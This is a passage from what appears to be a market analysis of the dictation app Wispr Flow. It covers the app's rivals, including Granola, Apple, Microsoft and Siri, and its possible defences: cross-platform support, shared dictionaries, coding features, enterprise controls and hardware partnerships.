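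The post doesn't show how many people did the same, and its views and likes measure only how funny people found the story. Customers who followed Wispr's instructions and kept using Flow had no funny story to post, so the email may have kept more subscribers than it lost. Puram may also have gone back to Flow later. Comparing November's cancellation rate with that of earlier months, among customers with and without Granola, would give much better evidence, but only Wispr has the data.

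Wispr and Granola each give away a version of the other's main product to win customers for their own. Wispr offers free basic meeting notes, and Granola offers free dictation. Fireflies, Monologue and Speechify have also worked on both products. Mehta thinks basic dictation may become free, and points to Willow and Fireflies as companies moving that way.

This supports Kraning's view that dictation is a way into a larger market. But many other companies are also using dictation to enter that market, and most of them don't charge for it. Wispr still charges teams on its Growth plan extra for unlimited notes. In November, it offered Growth teams that had chosen only dictation a free trial of the notetaker until the end of the month.

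### Wispr's defences

Wispr can defend itself most easily against Apple and Microsoft by working across operating systems. Someone with a Windows laptop and an iPhone would need two built-in tools, with different shortcuts and possibly different spellings of the same names, whereas Flow works on both devices. Sacra notes a gap, though, since Flow keeps separate transcript histories on computers and Android phones. Spokenly covers all the same systems, so this defence is much weaker against small developers.

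Wispr also depends on the owners of the operating systems it runs on. TechCrunch reports that since iOS 26.4, some dictation apps have needed extra steps before a user can speak through their keyboards. Apple then announced improved dictation of its own, built into the standard keyboard. Apple may have had privacy reasons for the restriction, but it makes the free option easier to use than the paid one.

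Personal dictionaries make leaving Flow a little harder. Sacra's *Wispr as Voice Workflow Layer* argues that learned vocabulary and voice commands for rewriting text will be harder to give up than basic accuracy. But a dictionary is only a list of words, and Eloquent can build one from Gmail in moments. A shared dictionary probably matters more, because one person can't replace Flow by changing a setting if 500 employees rely on the same spellings of clients and products.

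Sacra also points to Flow's features for programmers. Flow can write "meeting time" as "meetingTime" or "meeting_time" to match the code's conventions, and it recognises file names and typed commands. It also connects with Warp, a program in which developers enter such commands. Companies that make general phone dictation have little reason to offer these features, but those that make coding tools with their own voice input might.

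Wispr can use its data on corrections to improve the product, a defence against rivals that doesn't depend on locking users in. Competitors that process speech on the device often give up this data. Superwhisper, for example, promises not to store recordings on its servers or train on them. Wispr's advantage lasts only as long as users notice that its dictation is more accurate.

Selling to companies looks like Wispr's strongest defence. Mehta observes that large companies tend to commit to software for a long time. The Enterprise plan lets an administrator install Flow on many computers, keep records of its use and block dictation in chosen apps, as a bank might want to do for its customer database. A free app from a single developer is unlikely to offer all of this. But Microsoft already sells software to the same companies and could add similar controls to its own dictation.

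A platform owner can use that position in meetings, for example. Carey reports that Microsoft Teams is introducing a control that lets administrators automatically block outside AI bots from meetings. Wispr's notetaker records on the user's device without sending a bot into the call, so this control should not affect it. But Zoom, Teams and Google Meet have their own transcription and summaries, and a company that already pays for them has less reason to buy another notetaker.

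Owning the operating system matters most for voice-to-outcome. Apple's new Siri can search a user's messages and emails, see what is on the screen and carry out actions across apps. In Mail and Messages, it can also match the way the user writes to each person. Wispr would have to ask for permission to do each of these things, and Apple could refuse.

Siri has limits that leave Wispr some room. Apple planned to launch it first in English, and at first not to offer it on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China. Siri also runs only on Apple's products, while many people use a work computer made by another company.

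Mehta expects Wispr and Granola to move into hardware through partnerships with manufacturers. With a ring or clip that had its own microphone and button, Wispr would no longer have to compete for the Fn key, but Flow could still put text into another app only if the phone or computer allowed it.
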